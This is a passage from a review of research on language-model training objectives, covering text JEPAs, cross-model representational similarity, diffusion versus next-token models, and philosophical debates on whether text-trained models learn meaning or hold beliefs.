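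The combined objective spread the representations out more than the masked objective did. Boukhari measured this with a uniformity score, which is 0 if every sentence has the same representation and about −4 if the representations point evenly in all directions. When each sentence was represented by the average of its token representations, the combined model scored between −0.13 and −0.31 on five datasets, and the masked model between −0.05 and −0.08. Both models scored much closer to 0 than to −4, so their representations were still far from evenly spread.

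The combined model's representations also contained less information about the exact words. Probes for this information were 5 to 9 points less accurate than with the masked model, while probes for meaning differed by less than a point. Boukhari describes this as a better balance between meaning and wording, but the balance improved because the model lost information about wording.

Performance on other tasks hardly changed. With the encoders frozen, these were the scores:

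| Task | Combined | Masked only |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (accuracy) | 67.6 | 68.7 |
| Recognising paraphrases (F1) | 63.1 | 59.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| Rating similarity (correlation) | 0.281 | 0.283 |

Boukhari suggests that the combined model spreads out sentences from the same class as well as sentences from different classes, which makes the classes harder for a simple classifier to separate. Longer training or a more flexible classifier might reveal an advantage for the combined model. Both models trained for only three epochs, and neither did well on these tasks.

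The experiment controls the data and the main encoder well, but not quite the computation. Boukhari describes the budgets as identical, but the combined model also ran a target encoder and a predictor at each step. If this extra computation had improved task performance, its effect would have been hard to separate from the effect of the objective.

### Text models without a token loss

There is a theoretical reason to keep both losses. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows that a collapsed model can predict its own next representation perfectly even when its only information about the next word is how common each word is. A perfect next-token predictor can also have errors in parts of its representation that don't affect which word it predicts. Those errors may matter if the model has to reason through several representations without producing text.

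But latent prediction on text can work without a token loss. An early example is data2vec, a 2022 method that predicts the representations of hidden parts of its input. According to Wyatt and colleagues, it was competitive on language, images and speech without predicting tokens. So predicting representations of text doesn't inevitably lead to collapse, although T-JEPA's collapse may show that this approach needs more careful design for text than for images.

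The closest 2026 counterexamples test something narrower than general language ability. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* argues that text JEPAs trained on well-chosen pairs can match the representations of image models at a far smaller scale than next-token models need. But a model could do this and still be unable to answer questions or write.

*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict representations of text from images and video. The 1.6-billion-parameter model beat established models such as CLIP on average across eight video-classification and eight video-retrieval datasets. Chen and colleagues report that it was comparable to older text-generating models, including InstructBLIP and QwenVL, on four tests of answering questions about images.

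VL-JEPA's success is compatible with Dinh and Vo's theory, because a picture and a question about it often leave little doubt about the answer. The same is true of a description and its code. Ordinary text leaves much more open, so a model trained on it may need to represent several possible continuations at once. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) moves toward this for images by replacing the usual single prediction with a probabilistic one. Training a similar model on ordinary text, with no token loss and as much data as a large language model, would test much better whether latent prediction can replace token prediction.

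## Do models trained on different objectives form the same internal representations?

Models trained on different objectives seem to share broad distinctions, such as which things belong to the same category, but there is little evidence that they represent finer details in the same way. They can also use the same information differently. Most of the evidence is indirect because the models being compared usually also learned from different data.

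Two models have similar geometry if both place the same inputs close together and the same ones far apart. They have similar content if a probe can recover the same information from each. They have similar use if that information affects their outputs in the same way. For example, two models might both represent whether a sentence is in the past tense, but only one might use this to choose the next verb.

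### Measuring similarity

Researchers mostly use three measures:

- Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so vectors at right angles score 0. It works within one model, but not directly between two separately trained models, because the third number in one model's vectors has nothing to do with the third number in the other's.
- CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares how two models arrange the same set of inputs. Let X and Y hold the two models' vectors, one row per input, after subtracting each column's average. CKA is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall size.
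- Mutual nearest neighbours takes the k inputs closest to a given input in each model, and finds what share of them appear in both lists. The score is the average over all inputs.

All three measures can mislead. Suppose two models represent "tea", "soup", "bus" and "taxi" with two numbers each. In both models, the first number is +10 for food and drink and −10 for vehicles. The second is +1 or −1, but in one model it marks short words and in the other it marks words that begin with "t". The second numbers are unrelated, yet the nearest-neighbour score for k = 1 is perfect, since the closest word to "tea" in both models is "soup", and the closest to "bus" is "taxi". CKA is 0.9999 because the first number is so much larger than the second. If the first number were also +1 or −1, CKA would be 0.5.

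Real models have similar problems. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) found that in some models, almost any two words had a cosine similarity near 1 if the average included the first token, whose activations are huge whatever the text. The study also compared Qwen2-0.5B with the encoder of FLAN-T5. CKA in the middle layers was about 0.81 before training and 0.01 after, while the nearest-neighbour score rose from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA to a few very large activations.

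### The platonic representation hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, summarise it as the claim that models with different architectures, data and objectives learn surprisingly similar representations, which become more alike as the models improve. The name comes from Plato's view that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms. On this hypothesis, text and photographs are both partial records of one world, and good models of either come to represent that world.

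If this is right, a strong masked diffusion model and a strong next-token model should resemble each other more than two weak ones do. The objective might affect only how quickly a model reaches the shared representation. That would undermine the complaint that next-token prediction teaches only surface wording. The hypothesis doesn't predict that small models trained on different objectives will be alike, so differences between them are weak evidence against it.

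Bangachev and colleagues propose a weaker kind of convergence. In their account, a representation is roughly a sum of vectors for an object's attributes, so "tea" might combine "hot" and "drink". An object has the same attributes for every model, but the objective can change the weight of each one. Objects that share most of their attributes would then be neighbours in any good model, while larger distances could differ between models. They also cite earlier work in which models with similar objectives were more alike.

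### LLaDA, Qwen2.5 and Dream

*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares LLaDA with Qwen2.5 and with Dream, a diffusion model initialized with Qwen2.5's weights. It measures the cosine similarity between each token's vectors at consecutive layers. A value near 1 means the layer hardly changed the vector's direction.

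In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 through layers 1 to 13 and was lowest in the last eight layers. Qwen2.5 and Dream had no such plateau, and Dream's pattern closely followed Qwen2.5's despite Dream's diffusion training.

High similarity doesn't prove that a layer is useless, because a small change of direction can carry important information. The researchers therefore skipped the layers with the highest similarity, never two in a row, and passed each vector on unchanged. These are the percentages of their original GSM8K scores that the models kept:

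| Layers skipped | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream, base | Dream, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 82 | 101 | 91 |
| 4 | 94 | 42 | 68 | 18 |
| 6 | 94 | 6 | 22 | 4 |

LLaDA's early layers seem nearly redundant for these maths problems, but the plateau may not fully explain its tolerance of skipped layers. With six layers skipped at random, LLaDA still kept 77% of its GSM8K score, far more than Qwen2.5 kept with four carefully chosen layers skipped. On the programming test HumanEval, LLaDA kept 83% of its score with six chosen layers skipped but only 36% with six random ones.

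Dream's results are harder to interpret. Goel and colleagues think diffusion training partly reorganised the model, because the base version held up better than Qwen2.5 with four or more layers skipped. But the instruction-tuned version held up worse, and it is the fairer comparison because the Qwen2.5 model was also instruction-tuned. Dream shows that a model can keep the layer pattern of its original training after its objective changes, so studies of converted models may underestimate how much diffusion training would change a model that started from random weights.

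Goel and colleagues conclude that the diffusion objective causes the redundancy in LLaDA. Their experiment can't establish this, because LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, number of layers and post-training. Qwen2.5 was trained on several times as much text, and a model trained on less text may use its early layers less. Qwen2.5 also solved only 62% of the GSM8K problems with no layers skipped, compared with 91.6% in the iLLaDA paper, so the test setup may have suited it badly. The next-token models that Nie and colleagues trained on LLaDA's own data would be a much better comparison.

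The cosine measurements also compare each model only with itself. They measure how much each layer changes a vector, not whether two models have similar vectors for the same text. Dream and Qwen2.5 could represent a text differently even if their layers change vectors by similar amounts, and LLaDA and Qwen2.5 could arrive at the same representation but build it up at different depths.

### Locality bias

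Goel and colleagues also compared the vectors of neighbouring tokens within each layer. These were very similar in LLaDA's early layers, but changed a good deal from one token to the next in Qwen2.5 and Dream. The researchers infer that diffusion training reduces recency bias, the tendency to rely too much on the latest words. But similarity between neighbouring vectors doesn't show which parts of a text a model uses to answer a question.

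In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 worked examples followed by a question, such as which of three words is an adjective. The prompt didn't state the rule, but ten of the examples followed it. The other 40 were distractors, such as choosing the largest number. The researchers moved the ten useful examples as a block to different positions in the prompt.

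LLaDA and Dream did best when the useful examples came immediately before the question, and their accuracy fell steadily as the examples moved away. When the researchers moved the question elsewhere in the prompt, both models still did best with the useful examples nearby. Both models therefore have a locality bias, meaning they rely more on information close to the hidden word, on either side. Dream generally did better when the examples came before the question, which may be an effect of its earlier next-token training.

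LLaDA may still use distant text somewhat more than a next-token model does. Piskorz and colleagues measured how strongly a small change to each input token affects the answer. Nearby examples mattered most in both kinds of model, but the effects were more evenly spread in the diffusion models, especially before instruction tuning. So Goel and colleagues may be right about a difference of degree, even though diffusion training doesn't remove the bias toward nearby text.

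Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the diffusion loss encourages the bias because dividing by the masking rate gives more weight to texts with few hidden words, where nearby context is usually enough to predict them. However, as explained earlier, the division only makes up for the smaller number of hidden words. A simpler explanation is that nearby words are usually the most informative in ordinary text, so a model will learn to rely on them under either objective.

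Diffusion training also has a side effect that can't occur in next-token models. Adding more masks after the one that stood for the answer steadily lowered LLaDA's accuracy, although the extra masks contained no information. Dream was more robust overall, but it still lost 6 to 8 points with about 20 extra masks. The researchers think masks are less central to how Dream works because it began as a next-token model.

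### Comparisons with an encoder and with untrained models

Cárdenas Piepereit compared three next-token models (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) with one another and with FLAN-T5's encoder, which has bidirectional attention and originally learned by restoring missing stretches of text. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 between the next-token models and 0.01 to 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. The nearest-neighbour scores overlapped, at 0.19 to 0.43 between the next-token models and 0.10 to 0.40 with FLAN-T5. The next-token models were therefore more similar to one another than to FLAN-T5 only by CKA, which large activations had distorted in the same study.

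A second test supports the CKA result. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to translate one model's representation of a question into another's. Between next-token models, the translation picked out the right question from 20 candidates 45% to 50% of the time. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, it did so 5% of the time, the same as guessing. The test used only one encoder and 20 questions, and FLAN-T5 differs from the other models in its attention as well as its objective. AI agents did most of the work under a single human author, so independent replication would be valuable.

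Two models can have a high similarity score without having learned the same thing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 next-token models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA similarity between two models was 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for untrained versions with random weights. A nearest-neighbour measure was also higher for the untrained models (0.592) than for the trained ones (0.435).

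Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the transformer architecture and that training drives models apart. The first conclusion seems right, so any comparison between objectives needs an untrained baseline. The second is less certain, because an untrained network may mostly preserve similarities already present in its input, such as repeated words. Training could replace these with learned similarities that two models only partly share, which would lower the similarity score even though the models had learned something in common.

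### The same captions with different objectives

The best-controlled comparison comes from *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, which LeCun co-wrote. The researchers trained text encoders of the same size on captions of 29,000 photographs, with five captions for each. They then compared each encoder with an image model that had learned from the photographs alone:

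| Training of the text encoder | Shared nearest neighbours (k = 10) | Right caption in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different captions of one photo | 6.2% | 13.3% |
| JEPA, fragments of one caption | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| Next-token prediction, single captions | 4.2% | 7.7% |
| Next-token prediction, pairs of captions of one photo | 4.3% | 8.3% |
| Untrained | 1.0% | 1.1% |

For the last column, the researchers rotated the image representations to best fit the text representations, using separate examples, and then searched among 1,000 captions.

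Predicting representations made only a small difference when the JEPA learned from fragments of one caption. In a larger experiment with text from 2.16 million web images, this kind of JEPA shared 5.3% of its neighbours with the image model, compared with 7.1% for next-token prediction. The JEPA that matched different descriptions of the same image shared 10.8%. So predicting representations instead of tokens doesn't by itself bring a text model closer to an image model.

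The objective still mattered when models trained on pairs of captions describing the same scene. The pairs barely helped the next-token model but helped the JEPA a great deal. The researchers argue that the two captions share the scene but not the wording, so a model that learns to match them will discard the wording, which a next-token model still needs.

A text JEPA with 109 million parameters, trained on descriptions of 940 million web images, reportedly agreed with the image model DINOv2 more than Qwen2.5 72B did (18.4% versus 15.4%). Many of the descriptions came from a model that had seen the images, which probably helped. The test also used only 1,024 image-text pairs, so it may measure little more than agreement about broad categories.

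### Images and text at a larger scale

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured similarity between models depends heavily on the number of pairs. The original evidence for the platonic representation hypothesis used the same 1,024 pairs. On these, DINOv2 and the next-token model OpenLLaMA shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours. When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours among 15 million pairs, the figure fell to 0.8%.

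In a small collection, a photo of a car may have only one other car to match. In a large one, the image model can match it to a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches its caption to another about the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they differ. When the researchers instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. The models therefore share broad categories but not the fine arrangement within them.

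Among a million image-caption pairs, stronger language models no longer shared more of their ten nearest neighbours with DINOv2. Longer captions increased the overlap, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the mismatch.

This result is only indirect evidence about objectives, because DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA also learned from different kinds of data. In Koepke and colleagues' more informative control comparisons, pairs of models for the same kind of data kept far more of their agreement in the large collections. One such pair was DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and CLIP's image encoder, which learned to match images with captions. This suggests that the fine arrangement depends more on the kind of data than on the objective, at least for images.

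### Agreement up to a rotation

Even two perfect next-token models might have representations with different geometry. The JEPA paper shows that the next-token objective determines an ideal model's representations only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. This preserves the information but changes the distances between representations. Under the paper's assumptions, a JEPA's representations are determined up to a rotation, which leaves those distances unchanged.

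It is therefore surprising that different language models' internal representations seem to roughly match after a rotation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026), Murphy and Brostow found, for each word, the vector that would most increase a model's tendency to produce that word when added to its internal state. They used 6,000 words to find the rotation that best matched one model's vectors to another's, then tested it on 300 new words. Adding a rotated vector from the first model changed the second model's outputs in much the same way as adding the second model's own vector. By this measure, a rotation did 92% as well as the best linear map.

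The method also worked between language and vision. It took the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" from a text-only language model, rotated it, and added it to the internal representation of half of an image in Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. Both halves showed a dog, but the model's answer for the altered half changed to "elephant". This worked 92% of the time across many pairs of objects.

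Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, which could explain the match, so Murphy and Brostow also tested image classifiers trained without text. Vectors still transferred in both directions, but with only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. About two thirds of the effect on the classifiers also applied to related classes, so a rotated vector for one breed of dog might mostly represent dogs in general. This fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that vision and language models mainly share broad categories.

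The result also depends on the objective more than the paper's title suggests. Image classifiers and language models both learn to choose from a fixed list of labels or tokens. DINOv2, which learned without labels, showed no such agreement with language models, even after the researchers added a simple classifier. If the objective made no difference, we would expect DINOv2 to match them too.

### Similar content and similar use

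Models trained on the same objective can have similar representations in their earlier layers and very different ones later. Usama and Chang compared models that all learned by next-token prediction, splitting each at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct. Average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

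A probe trained on one model was 66% accurate at predicting whether another model would answer correctly, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. This is weak evidence of shared content. There was even less evidence that the models used this information, since removing it changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of their answers.

Cárdenas Piepereit tested whether one model can use another's representations by translating a representation and inserting it into the second model as it generated text. This had a measurable effect for one of three pairs of next-token models. For that pair, the text was usually only related to the original question; for example, a question about the wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have.

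The evidence best supports the view that models trained on different objectives represent similar content at a coarse level. Boukhari's two encoders, for example, differed in geometry, but probes for meaning did almost equally well on both. The evidence is mixed on whether models use that content in the same way. Masked diffusion and next-token models both favor nearby text, but they differ in whether they can use a fact in the reverse of the order in which it was stated.

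None of these studies directly compared the geometry of a masked diffusion model with that of a next-token model trained on the same text. Vicentino's two small models are public, so researchers could start by comparing their representations of new stories using CKA and nearest neighbours, with untrained copies as a baseline. They could then transfer representations between the models to test whether each can use the other's.

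## Does the argument that text carries only form depend on the objective?

The best-known argument that language models can't learn meaning applies to any model trained only on text, whether it predicts the next word or fills in hidden ones. The main replies don't depend on the objective either. Training matters more in theories that tie a state's meaning to its function, but even they give little reason to single out next-token prediction.

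### Form, meaning and the octopus

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to convey about something outside language, such as the window in "Open the window!" They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Expressions also have a standing meaning, which stays the same across conversations and helps listeners work out the intent.

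Text contains expressions but not the intents behind them, so Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on text has no way to learn how expressions relate to intents.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is so good at finding patterns that it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself.

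The octopus can manage small talk. When A describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, the octopus can call it a great idea, because B has said such things before. But it can't build the catapult or discuss how to improve it, because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. When a bear attacks A and A asks how to make a weapon with only some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

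Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so this has not held up as a prediction about behaviour. But Bender and Koller accept that a system with enough text might score well on many tests without understanding, and they say that the amount of text is irrelevant to their point. Their remaining claim is about what a model can learn from text in principle.

### Changing the objective but not the data

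That claim depends on what the training data leaves out. The octopus could practise by covering random words in old messages and guessing them, or by guessing several future words at once, and it would still have seen only messages. So switching to masked, diffusion or multi-token training does not affect the argument. Bender and Koller applied it to BERT as much as to GPT-2, and when they warn that test scores can mislead, they cite two studies in which BERT had picked up accidental patterns in the test data.

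Bender and Koller make the same point about the programming language Java. They imagine training a model on Java code without ever showing it what the programs do, then asking it to run one. They admit that the test is unfair because the training data lacks the necessary information, and say that this is why it is instructive. They also accept that a learner might learn what Java means if it could recognise and interpret the unit tests in public code, which state what output a program should give for a certain input. This exception also concerns the data, because the same unit tests would be available to a model trained on any objective.

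A JEPA trained on text predicts representations instead of words. Its target encoder computes those representations from text, so they contain no new information about the world, though they may seem closer to meaning. Bender and Koller reject a similar idea when they argue that meaning can't be a relation between sentences and a deeper kind of grammatical structure, since a model could perhaps learn that structure from form alone.

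Paired texts are a harder case. In the experiment that trained text models on pairs of photo captions, the pairing indicated that two differently worded sentences described the same scene. Bender and Koller allow that a dataset goes beyond form if it specifies relations of meaning between texts, for example by labelling which sentences follow from which. The caption pairs meet that standard, and they helped the JEPA much more than the next-token model. The objective can therefore affect how much a model gains from information about meaning, even though that information has to come from the data.

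Another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments almost describes a JEPA trained on video. A system learns from English text and from a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. Then someone shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller expect the system to fail however it learns from the photographs, as long as that training involves only images. A video JEPA might likewise learn a good deal about how dogs move without learning that "dog" is the word for them.

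Bender and Koller think a model could learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that the data reflects what speakers intend. VL-JEPA and the language model Qwen3-VL were both trained on data of this kind, images paired with text. Any improvement in learning meaning comes from connecting words to pictures, which developers can do whether the model predicts embeddings, as VL-JEPA does, or next tokens, as Qwen3-VL does.

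Bender and Koller suspect that children need more than this. They cite reports that Dutch-speaking children who watch German television don't learn German, and that infants learning English can pick up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from a screen. If the same were true of machines, video with speech would not be enough, and a model would need to interact with people. But models that learned only from captioned images can match many words to the right pictures, so interaction doesn't seem necessary for learning the names of visible things.

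### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning depends mainly on reference, the connection between words and things. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such thing can exist. They also understand "postage stamp" without having considered everything that could count as one, such as a microscopic stamp or one made of glass. Something is a postage stamp roughly because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered.

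On this view, a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts, such as payment, letters and delivery. Similarly, the equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without defining each separately, and most people who use it could say little about what force ultimately is. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. The octopus lacks a reference for "coconut" but may have much of the rest of the concept's role.

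They argue that text contains clues to these roles because people's concepts shaped the text. They compare this to mathematical results on reconstructing the geometry of a complicated system from a record of a single changing quantity. They also mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. It was never given a zinc ion in training, yet it often correctly arranges the parts of a protein around the place where one belongs. AlphaFold isn't a next-token model, so if the example supports their argument, it does so for other objectives too.

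Piantadosi and Hill say that no one can determine what a model means from its architecture, training data or objective, only from how its internal states relate to each other. The objective could still matter indirectly, by making those relations better or worse. A next-token model that can name Daphne Barrington's film when given her name, but can't name her when given the film, has learned only part of the role that each name plays. With masked training, a model learns more of that role. This would be a small gain in meaning under Piantadosi and Hill's theory, but only a better grasp of form for Bender and Koller.

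The reply depends on a conceptual-role theory, and such theories have a well-known difficulty. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that several different sets of things could stand in the same relations to one another, so a network of relations may not determine which set the concepts are about.

### Could a model learn reference from text?

A bolder reply is that the relations among words in text may be distinctive enough to determine what the words refer to. For example, people talk about red and orange in more similar ways than red and blue, because red and orange look more alike. If the similarities among words matched the similarities among things closely enough, and there were only one way to pair them, a learner could connect words to things without anyone pointing to an example.

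Goldstein and Levinstein describe evidence for part of this. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, a few examples that linked names for shades of red to numerical colour codes. It could then link names for shades of blue to their codes. Other researchers found that Llama 2's activations contained something like a map, and that they could use a simple probe to read the locations of cities and landmarks from it.

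But GPT-3 needed the examples. Patel and Pavlick also tested it on directions in a grid, and it could adapt when they rotated the grid so that "left" no longer meant left. The relations it had learned between directions were therefore compatible with more than one way of connecting them to the grid, and the examples determined which was right. The experiments that rotated a language model's vectors to match those of an image model also relied on examples, using thousands of matched words to find the rotation. Koepke and colleagues found that image and language models share broad categories but not fine detail, which is another reason for doubt because matching individual words to things would need the detail.

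Bender and Koller discuss a related case, in which models learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, with no translated examples. They accept that their conclusion would seem to be contradicted if such systems became as accurate as ordinary translation systems. They could instead say that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

None of this depends on predicting the next word. The similarities come from how people use words, so a masked model can learn them too. Word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, captured some of them by predicting missing words from nearby ones.

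### Recovering entailment from the probabilities of texts

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's probabilities carry information about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

The idea is that people avoid saying things their listeners already know. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I have a cat", but might well add "One is orange". The theory behind the test assumes that the probability of a sentence rises with the new information it gives the listener and falls with its length and complexity. From this, Merrill and two other researchers had derived a score for whether sentence x entails sentence y:

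log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

Here xy is x followed by y, and $ marks the end of a text. The first two terms compare adding y after x with stopping after x. The other two compare repeating y with saying it once. If x entails y, then y is as redundant after x as it is after itself, so the score should be about zero.

Suppose that after "I have two cats", a speaker is 1,000 times as likely to stop as to add "I have a cat", and after "I have a cat", 1,000 times as likely to stop as to repeat it. The score is log(1/1000) − log(1/1000) = 0. Now suppose the added sentence is "One is orange". If the speaker is only 10 times as likely to stop as to add it after "I have two cats", and 1,000 times as likely to stop as to repeat it after saying it once, the score is log(1/10) − log(1/1000) = 4.6.

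Merrill and colleagues calculated the score with six families of next-token model, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, on four large sets of human-labelled sentence pairs. The score separated entailed pairs from others better than chance, and better than a baseline that used only sentence length. Models that predicted ordinary text better also tended to separate the pairs better.

On all four sets, entailed pairs scored higher than the others, although the theory predicts lower scores. On a smaller set about the words "and" and "or", the test worked in the predicted direction.

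To find out why, the researchers looked for sentences in real text that followed from the five sentences before them. If people always avoided redundancy, fewer than one in 20,000 sentences should be of this kind. The actual rate ranged from about one in 400 on Wikipedia to one in 50 in a collection of news articles. Many of these sentences repeated an earlier point for emphasis, and others summed up or drew a conclusion. Merrill and colleagues think the scores may be reversed because people often explain something and then state the conclusion, but they don't have a full theory. They also acknowledge that errors in the models' probabilities could be responsible.

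The experiment supports the claim that text probabilities carry information about entailment. It is weaker evidence that a learner could extract this information from text alone, because someone with only the text would not have known whether a high or low score indicated entailment. The researchers needed labelled pairs to find out, and the answer varied with the kind of sentence.

The test uses only the probabilities of whole texts, so it doesn't require next-word prediction, despite the paper's title. An ideal masked diffusion model would give the same probabilities. Researchers could repeat the experiment with LLaDA, using an exact likelihood. A model trained at a fixed masking rate may not determine these probabilities, and a JEPA trained without a token loss doesn't provide any.

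How much the result matters for meaning depends on what one thinks meaning is. Merrill and colleagues say that if semantics consists only of knowing which sentences entail which, then a model could in principle learn semantics from text. Bender and Koller could accept the experiment and reply that entailment relates sentences to other sentences, not to things in the world.

### Does the function of a state depend on the objective?

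Teleosemantic theories give training a more direct role. On these theories, what a state represents depends on its function, which in turn depends on why selection favoured it. A frog's visual system evolved partly because it helped frogs catch flies. When a frog shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt, we can say it mistook the dirt for a fly, because its visual state has the function of tracking flies.

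Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of selection. Weight settings that reduce the loss tend to persist, as useful traits do in evolution. Genetic mutations are random, while training adjusts the weights directly towards a lower loss, but they see no reason why this difference should matter. If they are right, the objective is relevant to meaning, since it determines which settings persist.

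Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, applies this kind of theory to pretraining. He considers a proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that an internal state is about the world only if it has a causal connection with what it represents and belongs to a system with a function that involves the world. Text can supply the causal connection, much as books connect us to Aristotle. The function is harder to find, because the training task seems to concern only relations between words.

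Grindrod imagines a complex artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. A model trained on it could still become very good at predicting the next token and write convincing new texts. Grindrod concludes that pretraining on next-token prediction doesn't plausibly give a model a function that involves the world.

Changing the objective does not affect this argument. A masked diffusion model could restore hidden tokens in the invented language, and a text JEPA could predict representations of missing parts of the text. Grindrod often describes the pretraining task as predicting missing words, and BERT is one of his examples of a large language model.

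If the argument works against text, it may also work against video. A video model could learn to predict computer-generated patterns that depict nothing, but few people would infer from this that a model trained on real scenes doesn't represent objects. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar objection to the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns in text without understanding them. They point out that people often credit image-recognition systems with representing features of the world, even though those systems also learn from patterns.

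Their main reply is that representing the world can be a means of predicting words. A model that understands some physics will predict a physics textbook better. Training would then favour states that track physical facts, and tracking those facts would be part of the states' function. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever helps animals reproduce, but a frog's visual states can still have the more specific function of tracking flies.

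This seems a good answer to Grindrod's case. Training on English might favour states that track the world, but training on the invented language would not, because tracking the world would not help there. Whether training on English does favour them is an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein cite, as evidence that it can, a small GPT that learned to represent the board from lists of Othello moves. Their reply applies equally to restoring hidden words, since knowing physics helps with that too.

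Grindrod argues that the words in a language model's output can have meaning because they belong to an existing language, even if nothing in the model has content of its own. On one theory he uses, people who know a thing directly can establish and maintain a name for it, and others can then use the name by joining the practice. Language models could join such practices but not maintain them. This argument also applies to a diffusion model that writes English, but it would not apply to a JEPA that produces only representations, because such a model doesn't use words.

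### Fit with the data or truth?

In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues assume that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask instead whether any of them are beliefs. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are a chef when you aren't. So a state is a belief only if truth is part of the standard for whether it is working properly.

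They argue that a model with only ordinary pretraining has no such states. It is trained to match the probabilities in its training text, and a state does well if it helps with that. Even an internal world model would be judged only by this standard, so a simple but false one would be working as it should if it predicted the text best.

Hofweber and colleagues describe the model's job as predicting the next token, but their argument doesn't depend on that objective. A masked diffusion model's job is to restore the tokens that were in the text, whether or not the text is true. The problem may be worse for a JEPA, because its job is to match representations from its own target encoder, whereas a token-prediction loss at least compares the model's output with something outside the model. A collapsed JEPA, which gives every input the same representation, matches its target encoder perfectly.

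The argument does allow the data and later training to make a difference. Hofweber and colleagues list three ways in which truth could become part of the standard:

- Developers reward truthful answers after pretraining.
- The model receives images or other perceptual input that its internal states respond to.
- Developers pretrain the model on text that they chose because it is true. Text that merely happens to be true would not be enough.

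Under the last of these, if two developers trained identical models on identical text, but one chose the text for its truth and the other for its style, only the first developer's model would have beliefs. Some philosophers accept odd results like this because they think a thing's function depends on its history. Others will see them as a reason to doubt the theory.

Goldstein and Levinstein's point about means and ends also counts against the argument. Evolution favours beliefs that help people survive and have children, and a useful false belief can do that as well as a true one. If a state that exists only as a means to something else can't have truth as its standard, then human beliefs don't seem to have that standard either. But the two papers don't directly contradict each other. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, and leave open whether they have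 beliefs, which they think would also require stable dispositions to act.

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a statement, if it has beliefs at all. They ask the model "Is it the case that …?" and add up the probabilities of answers that agree, such as "yes" and "indeed", and separately those of answers that disagree. The strength of belief is the probability of agreement divided by the sum of both. If a model gives 0.6 to agreement and 0.2 to disagreement, the strength is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. They define this with next-token probabilities, but a masked diffusion model could provide the same kind of figure if someone put masks after the question.

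### Are language models just next-token predictors?

People sometimes dismiss language models as just next-token predictors. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) reply in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and many people use it as a lubricant. But the company doesn't seem to have changed the formula to make it lubricate better, so Grzankowski et al. say it is still just a water displacer.

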